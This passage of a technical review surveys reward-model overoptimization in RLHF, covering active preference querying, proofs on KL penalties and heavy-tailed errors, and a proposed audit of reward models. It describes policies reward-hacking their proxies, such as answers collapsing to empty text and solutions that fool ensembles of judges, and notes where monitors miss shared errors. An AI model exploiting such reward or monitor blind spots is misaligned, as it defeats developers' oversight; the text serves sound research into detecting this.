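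Yet DeltaQwen produced the best policy of any method when the researchers used DPO with the original prompts, so data that trains a good policy can make a poor reward model. The strong-pair methods produced poor reward models and poor policies. This result fits poorly with *Chasing the Tail*, where comparing great answers improved policies, although that paper used rubrics rather than a fitted reward model.

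### The case for near-tied pairs

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) also gives a theoretical argument for querying close pairs. The goal is to predict the winner of every pair in a fixed pool. The paper assumes that the difference in true reward is a weighted sum of features and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. As labels arrive, the method estimates each pair's reward difference and a confidence interval around it.

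If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, the winner is clear and further labels for that pair are wasted, even if the interval is wide. Zhao and Jun therefore choose the pair with the largest value of

remaining uncertainty = half-width of the interval − |estimated gap|

A pair with an estimated gap of 2 and a half-width of 1.5 scores −0.5, so its winner is settled. A pair with an estimated gap of 0.1 and a half-width of 0.4 scores 0.3 and is worth querying, even though its gap is known more precisely than the first pair's.

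Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can greatly reduce the number of labels required. Suppose there are d pairs, each depending on a different feature. All but one have a true gap of 1, and the last has a much smaller gap, ε. A method that always queries the widest interval spreads its labels almost evenly, so every pair receives roughly as many as the pair with the smallest gap requires, and the total grows in proportion to d/ε². Under Zhao and Jun's rule, the total grows in proportion to d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

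The rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives on human comparisons collected by Bai and colleagues. Zhao and Jun trained only a final scoring layer on a frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma model. When they used the scores to pick the best of eight answers, two larger reward models also tended to score the rule's choices higher, although some of the differences could be due to chance.

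The half-width term matters because querying only near ties can fail badly. Zhao and Jun built an artificial pool of 100 pairs described by 15 features. Sixty were easy, with gaps between 0.61 and 1, and varied in many ways. The other 40 were hard, with gaps below 0.1, and all varied in much the same way. A rule that queried the pair with the smallest estimated gap used most of its labels on the 40 hard pairs. Those labels gave little information about the other directions of variation, and the rule settled the winner of fewer pairs than any other method, including random choice.

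This experiment is the cleanest demonstration that concentrated queries leave a model uncertain elsewhere, because the labels followed the assumed model exactly and the reward model had the right form. However, it measured how many predictions exceeded their margin of error, not how many were wrong. A reward model can order a pair correctly even when the data are insufficient to establish the order.

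The theory favours close pairs, whereas *ActiveUltraFeedback* found that datasets of very close pairs gave the worst results apart from DeltaQwen. Part of the disagreement comes from how many labels each pair can have. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the true reward gap is 0.2, the labeller prefers the better answer only 55% of the time, and the majority needs about 270 independent labels to have a 95% chance of being right. With a gap of 2, three labels are enough. Zhao and Jun's method can return to a hard pair, or to others with the same features, until the evidence is clear. *ActiveUltraFeedback* collected one comparison per prompt, and repeating it would not have helped if the judge consistently preferred the wrong answer.

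Zhao and Jun's goal also differs from that of policy training. They count a mistake on a near tie as heavily as a mistake on an obvious case, but when training a policy, choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal answers does almost no harm. They leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the policy trained on it.

Neither result supports a simple conclusion about the frontier. Zhao and Jun's rule would query two equally bad answers as readily as two equally good ones. The strong-pair methods in *ActiveUltraFeedback* chose pairs that were close in quality, but only from among the best answers. Many of those answers also came from the same few large, recent models, so the two answers in a pair may have differed in few respects. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, a label on such a pair provides little information even if the answers are nearly equal in quality.

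### When every answer comes from the current policy

Choosing pairs carefully may matter less when all the candidates come from one model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) compared active and random selection in online DPO, where the current policy keeps generating new answers to compare. The active method first picked the prompts on which the policy's answers varied most, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implicit reward, a score that DPO derives from how much training has changed the probability of each answer.

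In tests of harmlessness with three small models and four judges, the active method had the higher average win rate over the starting model in six of the 12 combinations, and random selection did in the other six. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection had the higher win rate for all three models, including one where it reached 85% and the active method reached 66%. The active method also took about 20 times as long per round of queries and training. Oh and colleagues tested only this one active method, on models with at most 7 billion parameters.

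This appears to conflict with *ActiveUltraFeedback*, because both the active method and DRTS select pairs with large gaps. But DRTS could choose among 30 models of very different ability, while Oh and colleagues had only one policy's answers, which probably differed less in quality. Implicit reward may also be a poor guide to which answer is better. It is harder to explain the conflict with Asghari and colleagues, whose active method beat random choice among the current policy's answers. Their rule selected pairs with an uncertain winner, whereas Oh and colleagues' rule selected pairs with a large gap, so the two studies may have tested different ideas.

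Oh and colleagues use "random" more narrowly than *ActiveUltraFeedback* does. They drew random pairs from the current policy's answers, so both of their methods concentrated queries on answers the policy was likely to produce. Their result is evidence about selecting pairs within the queried region. They did not fit a separate reward model, so they had none to test outside that region.

The active method seemed to prevent some collapses. With Gemma-2B and a weak reward model as the judge, accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 12 percentage points under random selection and by less than half a point under active selection. The drop under random selection was severe in some of its three runs and small in others.

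New queries could not prevent these collapses when the reward model labelling them was wrong. In a training run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, a reward model designed for safety, the policy's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters until, by step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty. Beaver still preferred the policy to the starting model more than 70% of the time. Ibarz and colleagues could close loopholes with new labels because their labeller knew the true game score, but in this run every new label came from Beaver.

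## When can a policy reach and exploit the poorly covered region?

Errors in a reward model matter only if they change what a policy does. Training makes overrated responses more common, so new queries soon include them. Underrated responses become rarer, and the reward model's errors on them are easy to miss.

Suppose a policy gives three kinds of response to a prompt. Most responses are ordinary. One in a hundred is fluent but wrong, and the reward model overrates it. Another one in a hundred takes an unusual approach that works better, and the reward model underrates it. The table shows a first round of training with β at 0.2 and a second round after new labels are added. Each round starts from the original policy, multiplies the probability of each response by exp(proxy/β) and rescales.

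| Kind of response | True reward | First proxy reward | Original share | Share after round 1 | Share after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 98% | 40% | 99.99% |
| Overrated | 0 | 2 | 1% | 60% | 0.007% |
| Underrated | 2 | 0 | 1% | 0.003% | 0.007% |

The first round lowers average true reward from 1.00 to 0.40. The developer then collects 1,000 comparisons from the trained policy, and about 480 of them pair an overrated response with an ordinary one. Labellers prefer the ordinary one 73% of the time, which is enough to bring the score of overrated responses down to about 0. The second round restores average true reward to 1.00.

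The underrated kind of response stays underrated because it becomes so rare in comparisons, falling from one in 50 under the original policy to about one in 18,000 after the first round and one in 7,300 after the second. If the developer had corrected its score as well, the policy would have produced it 60% of the time and earned an average of 1.60. An accuracy test on pairs from the original policy would hardly reveal the problem, because 96% of those pairs contain two ordinary responses.

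A smaller β makes both errors harder to correct. At β = 0.1, 99.6% of responses in the first round are the overrated kind, so nearly every query compares two of them, and only about 9 in 1,000 compare one with an ordinary response. Once labels have corrected that error, the underrated kind appears in about one comparison in a million.

### Why underrated options stay underrated

Employers correct their mistakes in the same lopsided way because they can see that a bad hire performs poorly, but not that a rejected applicant would have performed well. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove a general version of this in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, for experiments that test promising options more often. Their theorem requires that a better average so far never makes the experimenter less likely to test an option again, and that the results of an option that is not chosen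 do not affect the choice among the others. Under these conditions, if an option's results affect how often it is tested, its recorded average will be lower than its true average in expectation.

Suppose a doctor has two treatments that each work half the time. The doctor tries each once, then gives the third patient whichever did better, or the first treatment if they tie. If the first treatment succeeds on its first try, the doctor always uses it again, and its recorded success rate falls from 100% to an average of 75%. If it fails, the doctor uses it again only if the other treatment also failed. Its recorded rate then rises to an average of 25%, but if the other treatment succeeded, it stays at zero. The first treatment's recorded rate therefore averages 43.75%, although its true rate is 50%.

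In simulations with three options, always choosing the option with the highest average so far left a lasting bias in the estimates, even for the best option. Adding a bonus for options with few tests soon removed that bias. The theorem concerns averages estimated separately for each option, whereas a reward model's low estimate of a response might be corrected through features it shares with responses that labellers still see.

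Without such help, a policy can take a very long time to reach the poorly covered region. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) studied online DPO with two possible responses, where the original policy rarely produces the better one. They prove that the method can, with a fixed probability, miss the better response for ½ × exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. This happens because the policy never tries the better response during those rounds, whereas the method in Li and Yan's example got stuck because of which responses it compared.

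A KL penalty keeps every response possible. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty changes no response's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β). They prove that a developer can rely on the current reward estimates, with no bonus for uncertain responses, and still learn efficiently as the number of rounds grows. However, their guarantee contains the same factor, which is 148 at β = 0.2 and about 10⁴³ at β = 0.01. Their method also draws one response in every pair from the original policy, which alone would put the underrated kind in about 10 of every 1,000 comparisons in the three-response example.

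### What repeated querying fixes

Wolf and colleagues measured how well new labels correct a reward model's overrating of responses. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model both to label comparisons and to measure true reward. The responses came from a 410-million-parameter policy, and the reward models they fitted had 70 million parameters. Each of the four rounds added comparisons on 1,000 prompts.

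With the first reward model, true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, true reward stayed above zero even at that divergence, as long as every round started from the original policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained at the end.

Restarting the policy each round mattered a great deal. When each round instead continued from the previous round's policy, average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses after so much training, which would leave an improved reward model with no better responses to reward.

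### When new labels do not help

Correction stops when the developer freezes the reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more comparisons from the original policy may not make up for this. If the reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly, training finds the best fit for the responses in the data, and the best fit for a later policy's responses is generally different. Suppose answers improve with length up to 300 words and then get worse, but the reward model can fit only a straight line. Even with unlimited comparisons of answers between 100 and 200 words, the fitted line would keep rising past 300 words.

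A new policy trained from scratch has to pass through behaviour that the old policy stopped producing long ago, which may be why the HalfCheetah reward models failed. A developer who downloads someone else's finished reward model has no labeller to correct its errors on such behaviour.

Dropping older comparisons can bring back an error that labellers have already corrected. In the three-response example, the policy hardly ever produces the overrated kind after the second round. If the developer then fits a fresh reward model only to comparisons of that policy's responses, the data will contain almost no comparisons that keep the overrated kind's score down.

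Wolf and colleagues trained every reward model from scratch, so only the comparisons carried over between rounds. Keeping all the comparisons gave higher true reward than keeping only the newest, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200, but it also gave the last reward model four times as much data. When they sampled from all rounds and held the total constant, true reward was only slightly higher than with the newest comparisons alone. The amount of data therefore seems to have mattered more than coverage of the older policies' behaviour, and training on only the newest comparisons caused no dramatic relapse within four rounds.

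Prompts can change even if the policy does not, for example when a new group of users asks for things that call for responses unlike any that labellers have compared. The twelfth version of Meta's social chat model showed how much a reward model's output can depend on the prompts.

More labels also don't help when labellers fail to recognise the fault. If they prefer the fluent wrong answer, training on more comparisons keeps its score high. The reward model then matches the labellers' judgement but not what the developer wanted. Wolf and colleagues' experiment could not reveal such faults because the same model labelled the responses and scored the results.

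### Stronger optimisation

A reward model can also fail when the developer optimises harder, even if the data, prompts and labellers stay the same. Suppose it scores every response correctly at 0.5 except for one in 10,000, which has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 1. The root-mean-square error on the original policy's responses is only 0.01, and a test on 1,000 random pairs would probably not include a bad response. A developer who draws 10 responses and keeps the one with the highest score will pick a bad one 0.1% of the time. With 10,000 responses, this rises to 63%, and average true reward drops from 0.5 to 0.18.

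Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse this kind of selection in general in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* Their upper bound on how far the selected response falls short of a good one has two terms, where N is the number of responses drawn and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error under the original policy. The first term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second is proportional to ε√N and comes from errors on rare responses. They also construct cases in which the loss grows almost as fast as ε√N, so low average error cannot guarantee a good result once N is large.

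No method of using the scores removes the problem entirely. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any method, there are cases with a shortfall of at least ¼ × ε√C. C is a response's probability under the good policy that the developer hopes to match, divided by its probability under the original policy, averaged over the good policy's responses. With ε = 0.01, the minimum shortfall in these cases is 0.025 if C is 100 and 0.25 if C is 10,000.

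These are worst cases, and a reward model's errors may fall on responses that never score highest. But on grade-school maths problems, Huang and colleagues found the pattern they predicted. As they drew more answers, accuracy first improved and then declined, while the proxy reward of the selected answers kept rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made such curves well known in 2023, using a large reward model in place of human labellers. True reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) mentions steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement as other possible shapes.

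Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the peak in true reward depends on the number of comparisons. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller, fitted smaller reward models to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and used each smaller model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. The peak grew about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward models, the logarithm itself fitted almost as well, but growth proportional to the number of comparisons fitted badly.

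In this theory, the KL divergence that a policy can usefully reach is roughly the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt. Doubling that divergence therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. With 300,000 relevant comparisons, the divergence is about 12.6. If users switch to prompts for which only one in 100 of those comparisons is relevant, it falls to about 8.

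The theory assumes that a comparison provides no information about responses outside the dataset, which is too pessimistic for a pretrained reward model. The pairs in the experiment came from one fixed policy and were chosen without regard to quality. Aouad and colleagues therefore measured how slowly more comparisons of that kind extend a reward model's useful range, but they did not test whether comparisons near the frontier would extend it faster or slower.

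### When the correlation breaks down

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a score that correlates with true reward across the behaviour of some reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that score earns less true reward than the reference policy did. Similarly, a hiring test can correlate with job performance among existing staff, but hiring on it might still make the workforce worse.

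In a traffic simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, the reference policy drives a few automated cars the way people drive. Under this policy, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so speed is a reasonable proxy. Cars trained to maximise average speed instead blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the reference data contained almost nothing about what happens when they do.

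The same breakdown occurred in all five of their tasks. The table gives median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose monitoring | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
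| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering (grid world) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The last two columns use the best penalty strength for each task, which a developer might not find without access to the true reward. Only the chat model's proxy was a learned reward model. In the other tasks, the proxy was hand-written, so those results show what happens when a correlation fails outside the reference data, but not how often learned reward models fail this way.

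The χ² (chi-squared) penalty did better than the KL penalty partly because Laidlaw and colleagues applied it to the situations policies get into as well as the actions they take. In the first three tasks and the grid world, the KL penalty in the table compares only the actions two policies take in the same situation. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. For the chat model, a response is a single action, so this distinction disappears, and the two penalties did about equally well.

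Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on true reward. If r is the correlation under the reference policy, and gains are in standard deviations under that policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Here χ² is the average ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's, taken over the trained policy's behaviour, minus 1. Suppose r is .80 and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the policy moved further from the reference for the same proxy gain and χ² is 4, the lower bound on the change in true reward is −0.25, so true reward may have fallen. A high correlation under the reference policy is therefore reassuring only if there is also a limit on how far the new policy moves.

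### What a KL penalty limits

A small KL divergence limits the damage if true reward is bounded. When true reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a divergence of K can change its average by at most √(K/2). A divergence of 0.02 can therefore lower that average by at most 0.1. At a divergence of 2, the bound is 1, which is the full range of the reward, so it no longer limits the damage. Wolf and colleagues' policies reached divergences above 200.

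Even a tiny KL divergence does not always limit the proxy reward. KL depends on the logarithm of a probability ratio, so it increases only slightly when a very rare response becomes an occasional one. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred adds about 0.09 to the KL divergence but about 100 to χ².

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that whether a policy can exploit this depends on how common very large errors are. It calls errors heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Suppose a fraction 1/t of a policy's responses are overrated by more than t points, which adds at least 1 point to its average proxy reward. The table compares the KL divergence this requires when the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, which is heavy-tailed, and when it is exp(−x).

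| Responses overrated by more than | How often the policy produces them | KL, heavy-tailed errors | KL, exponential errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 100 points | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 points | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the policy can gain the extra point with almost no divergence by exploiting rarer and more extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can raise its proxy reward without limit this way while its divergence shrinks towards zero and its true reward is no better than the reference policy's. With light-tailed errors, the extra point always requires a non-negligible amount of divergence. If those errors are also independent of true reward, and true reward is light-tailed and has no upper limit, they prove that weakening the penalty can raise true reward without limit.

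The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. Scores for text from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring text, which could not cover all possible text, also found nothing worth exploiting. A policy that produced the search's best result 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward while adding about 13 to the KL divergence. If light tails are typical, heavy-tailed errors do not explain the overoptimization that other researchers have measured, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true reward.

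One of their examples shows why such dependence matters. True reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores responses exactly right unless their true reward is between −1 and 1, where it adds a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward.

If the developer keeps only responses that score above 1, their average true reward is 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers that average to 0.34, whereas an exact reward model would have given 3.28. Only about 3% of the responses that score above 3 have a true reward above 3. Middling responses are so much more common than excellent ones that, even though the reward model only occasionally overrates them by a large amount, they make up most of the highest-scoring responses.

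Queries near the frontier could produce a reward model of this kind, accurate about excellent responses and erratic about middling ones.

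## How can errors outside the queried region be detected?

Such a reward model would pass a test that contained only excellent responses. To find its errors, the developer has to collect labels on the kinds of response that the queries missed. The Air Forces did the equivalent when they trained men regardless of their scores. This is much cheaper for reward models, because a bad answer to a test prompt usually costs no more to label than a good one and does no harm.

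### A group-by-group audit

The audit below follows from the arguments so far. It is a proposal, not an established protocol.

1. Choose prompts that match the intended use, and keep them out of the reward model's training data.
2. Collect responses from five sources: a weak policy, an intermediate policy, the frontier policy, checkpoints saved early in the frontier policy's training, and a search for high proxy scores, such as the highest-scoring of 1,000 samples.
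3. Draw pairs of responses at random, both within each source and across every combination of two sources. This gives five kinds of pair within sources and ten across them.
4. Ask labellers to compare each pair without telling them the scores or the sources, and send some pairs to two labellers.
5. For each kind of pair, report the reward model's accuracy, calibration and signed error.

The weak policy and the early checkpoints cover behaviour that a new policy would pass through during training, and the search covers behaviour that strong optimisation might find.

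Signed error shows whether the reward model overrates or underrates one source of responses relative to another. It is the average predicted chance that a response from the first source beats one from the second, minus the share of comparisons the first source actually wins. Suppose the reward model gives search results an average 80% chance of beating frontier responses, but labellers prefer them only 30% of the time. The signed error is +50 percentage points, so the reward model overrates search results. A negative signed error would mean it underrates them, and new queries rarely correct underrating. When both responses come from the same source, the error has no such direction, but the developer can still subtract the reward model's accuracy from its average confidence in the response it favours. A positive difference means the model is overconfident.

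Pairs across groups can reveal errors that pairs within them cannot. In the earlier example, the true reward was 3 points for correctness plus up to 1 point for style, and the reward model gave correctness no weight. If style is spread evenly and one group contains correct answers and the other wrong ones, an audit would find:

| Kind of pair | Accuracy | Best possible accuracy | Signed error for the correct answer |
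|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct answers | 58% | 58% | – |
| Two wrong answers | 58% | 58% | – |
| One correct, one wrong | 52% | 95% | −45 points |

The reward model does as well as any model could within each group, so the fault appears only when labellers compare a correct answer with a wrong one.

The table also shows why raw accuracy is hard to interpret, since even a perfect reward model would have low accuracy on close pairs. Pairs with two labels help to estimate the highest achievable accuracy. If two labellers, judging independently, agree on a share a of the pairs, that accuracy is at most (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. A reward model can therefore match the labels more often than labellers match each other. For example, if the labellers agree on 62.5% of pairs, the model's accuracy can be up to 75%.

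### Why the proxy should not define the groups

Sorting responses into bands by proxy score would be simpler, but it can hide the errors that the audit needs to find. In the earlier example with three kinds of response, the top band would contain only fluent wrong answers, and the bottom band only the unusual answers that worked better. A developer who labelled only high-scoring responses would never see an underrated one. Sorting by score would also narrow the range of scores within each band, which lowers accuracy there even for a good reward model.

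Within each source, random sampling gives an underrated response the same chance of being picked as an overrated one, so the sample serves the same purpose as the unselected cadets.

The match is imperfect for the frontier policy if the same reward model trained it, because that policy already favours responses with high proxy scores and even a random sample of its output has been indirectly selected. The weak policy and early checkpoints are less affected. The search deliberately uses the proxy to imitate what training does. The developer should report the search results separately, because they can show that a bad response with a high score exists, but not how often a policy would produce it.

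### How many labels an audit needs

To estimate an accuracy p to within a margin m at 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

independent comparisons. For an accuracy near 75% and a margin of 5 points, this gives 288, or about 290. Covering all 15 kinds of pair would take 4,350 labels, which is less than 4% of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected. The formula assumes independent pairs, so it is safest to draw only one pair per prompt for each kind.

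With 290 labels for each of two kinds of pair, a real difference between 80% and 70% accuracy would reach statistical significance about four times in five. Detecting a 5-point difference as reliably would take nearly 1,200 labels for each kind. Across 15 independent 95% confidence intervals, the chance that at least one misses the true value is 54%, so a surprising result may be a false alarm and should be checked on fresh pairs of the same kind.

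Calibration error takes more data to estimate than signed error because the pairs must be split into bins. With 290 pairs in ten equal bins, a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an error of about 6 points from chance alone. Signed error is therefore more useful for a small group.

To estimate how often a reward model fails seriously, a developer can test it on pairs in which the better response is beyond doubt, such as a program that works and one that crashes. If the model ranks all 300 pairs correctly, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%, because a model with a 1% failure rate would have only a 4.9% chance of ranking them all correctly. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 pairs without a failure.

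Even an error rate of 1% can be too high under strong optimisation, which favours rare responses that the reward model overrates. The bound on this rate also applies only to the kind of pair the developer sampled. Finding no errors in 300 pairs of a weak policy's answers does not bound the error rate among responses found by a search, so the audit needs samples of both.

### Watching a policy train

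Several other methods need fewer labels or find errors at a more useful moment, but each has a blind spot.

| Method | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning test | Those that a policy trained from scratch runs into | Those on responses that the new policy never produces |
| Tracking proxy against truth during training | Overrated responses, once the policy produces them | Underrated responses that the policy has stopped producing |
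| Disagreement within an ensemble | Those that differ between reward models | Those that all the reward models share |
| Referral to a stronger judge | Wrong predictions on unfamiliar pairs | Confident wrong predictions, and the judge's own mistakes |
| Conflict with the base policy | High scores for responses the policy rarely gives, and the reverse | Mistakes common to the reward model and the policy |

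A relearning test can expose errors like those in the HalfCheetah reward models, but it requires a full training run and some way to measure the new policy's true reward.

A developer can instead compare the proxy reward with the ground truth while the main policy is still training. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did this for maths problems, where answers can easily be checked against a key. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 steps, sampling 256 answers per step, or 25,600 per run. The reward was a larger model's estimated probability that the final answer was correct. Before training, they adjusted these estimates using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then froze the reward. They checked every sample against the answer key but did not use the results in training.

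Over the 25,600 samples, the reward had a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that took its probabilities from the same large model's next-word predictions. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's actual accuracy throughout, so the policy showed no sign of exploiting it. Accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost exactly as much as when the answer key supplied the reward.

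The direction of the error depended on the prompts. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the original policy mostly failed, the average estimated probability was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. The reward was about 5 percentage points too low on the full set of problems and 11 points too high on the hard ones. In a suitable mix of the two, these errors would have nearly canceled out, leaving an average error close to zero. Developers should therefore report signed error by type of prompt as well as by source.

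This was a favourable case for a learned reward, since the runs were short and correctness is easier to define than helpfulness. Agnihotri and Kapoor also used one random seed per reward. The experiment still shows how closely a developer can track a reward when checking is easy. When the ground truth is human preference, the developer could compare random samples from each checkpoint with fixed responses from the original policy, and plot the reward model's predicted win rate beside the actual one. About 290 labels per checkpoint would be enough to reveal a large gap.

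### When reward models agree

Disagreement between several reward models is a popular warning sign because it requires no new labels. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, describe it as the most common uncertainty-based way to choose queries. Training several networks takes a lot of computation, so they instead train one and keep a probability distribution over a few directions in which its parameters could change. They update that distribution after each label and can draw as many plausible reward models from it as they need. On simulated control tasks, their method was at least as well calibrated as the alternatives and much faster.

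Disagreement among reward models cannot reveal an error they all share, even if the measure of disagreement takes less compute or is better calibrated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error on a response into a shared part and an individual part. Averaging J models does not change the shared part, but it divides the variance of the individual part by J. Disagreement depends only on the individual part. The table applies their formulas to two ensembles of five reward models. All figures are standard deviations.

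| | Shared error | Individual error | Disagreement | Error of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.02 |
| Ensemble B | 0 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

The models in ensemble B disagree twice as much as those in ensemble A, but their average score is less than half as far from the truth. This difference matters more when a developer keeps the response with the highest average score out of K. If the errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution, the expected overstatement of that response's quality, apart from any constant offset for the prompt, is at most √(2v × log K), where v is the variance of the average score's error. For K = 100, this bound is 3.1 for ensemble A and 1.4 for ensemble B.

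Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can find the shared part of the models' error. If the true quality of some responses were higher by any amount, and every model's error on them were lower by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same. Identical scores can therefore come from five models that correctly score an excellent response or from five that overrate a poor one.

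Averaging worked well in one of the grid worlds described earlier, but it has worked less well for reward models built on language models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined five tricks that policies used to raise their proxy reward, and every member of the ensemble scored the resulting responses highly. In one case, the preferred responses in the training data were slightly longer than the rejected ones, and every member wrongly extrapolated this pattern to the trained policy's far longer responses.

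*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar failure when several language models judged answers to grade-school maths problems. Using several judges made the reward smoother, but late in training their combined reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell. This happened because the policy had found reasoning patterns that most of the judges accepted even when the solution was wrong.

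Finding errors that all the reward models share requires an outside check, but the check has errors too. If a developer treats a stronger model's ratings as the truth, any random error in those ratings looks like an error shared by all the reward models. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two checks with unrelated errors, such as a program that verifies answers and a separate judge. The developer measures the reward models' errors against each check and calculates the covariance between the two sets of measurements. The checks' own random errors then cancel out on average. Two closely related language models would be a poor choice because their errors are unlikely to be independent.

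### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) estimates uncertainty with a single reward model that reads both responses and predicts which is better. The method distinguishes pairs that are close in quality from pairs that are unlike the training data. It refers only the second kind to a stronger judge, because a stronger judge cannot help much when two responses are about equally good.

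The reward model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 6,766 comparisons. The judge was DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before it answers. Xu and colleagues tested the combination on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 pairs designed to expose a preference for style over substance. For comparison, they also referred the same number of pairs to the judge at random.

| Share of pairs referred | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs referred | Accuracy, random pairs referred |
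|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Uncertainty predicted error better than chance at every level. This is more encouraging than the result of an earlier study of ensembles by Gleave and Irving (2022), which, according to Afrin and Shihab, found that estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to error.

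Many confident mistakes remained, however. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, the reward model alone was right 44.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and DeepSeek-R1 alone was right 78.9% of the time. With 44% of all pairs referred to DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on the hardest part was 65.3%. DeepSeek-R1 accounted for at most about 21 points of the remaining 34.7% error, since that was its error rate when it judged every pair. At least about 14 points therefore came from pairs on which the reward model was wrong but not uncertain enough to refer.

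Referral also improved policies less than it improved benchmark accuracy. Without referral, the trained policy won 28.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended instructions. With about 18% of pairs referred, it won 29.8% when the pairs were chosen by uncertainty and 28.5% when they were chosen at random.

For an audit, the developer could have people label the pairs the reward model is uncertain about, which Xu and colleagues also suggest. These labels should supplement the random sample rather than replace it, because a test made up only of uncertain pairs would miss errors the model makes confidently.

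### Conflict between the reward model and the policy

Another warning sign is a high proxy reward for a response the policy would rarely give, or a low one for a response it would often give. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) measure this by sampling several responses to each prompt from the policy before reward training. They express each response's proxy reward and log-probability as standard deviations above or below the average for that prompt. The conflict score is the absolute difference between the two. For example, a response 1.5 standard deviations above average in reward and 0.5 below average in log-probability has a conflict score of 2.0. They collect labels for prompts where the average conflict score is high and ranking the responses by reward also gives a different order from ranking them by probability.

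A high conflict score does not by itself show that the reward model is wrong, because the reward may be correcting a bad habit of the policy. In other cases, both models lack relevant knowledge. In Liu and colleagues' safety experiment, one response explaining how to dispose of toxic chemicals secretly received a high reward, apparently because neither model's training data had covered environmental damage. They treat all high-conflict cases as worth labelling because the two situations are difficult to tell apart without outside help.

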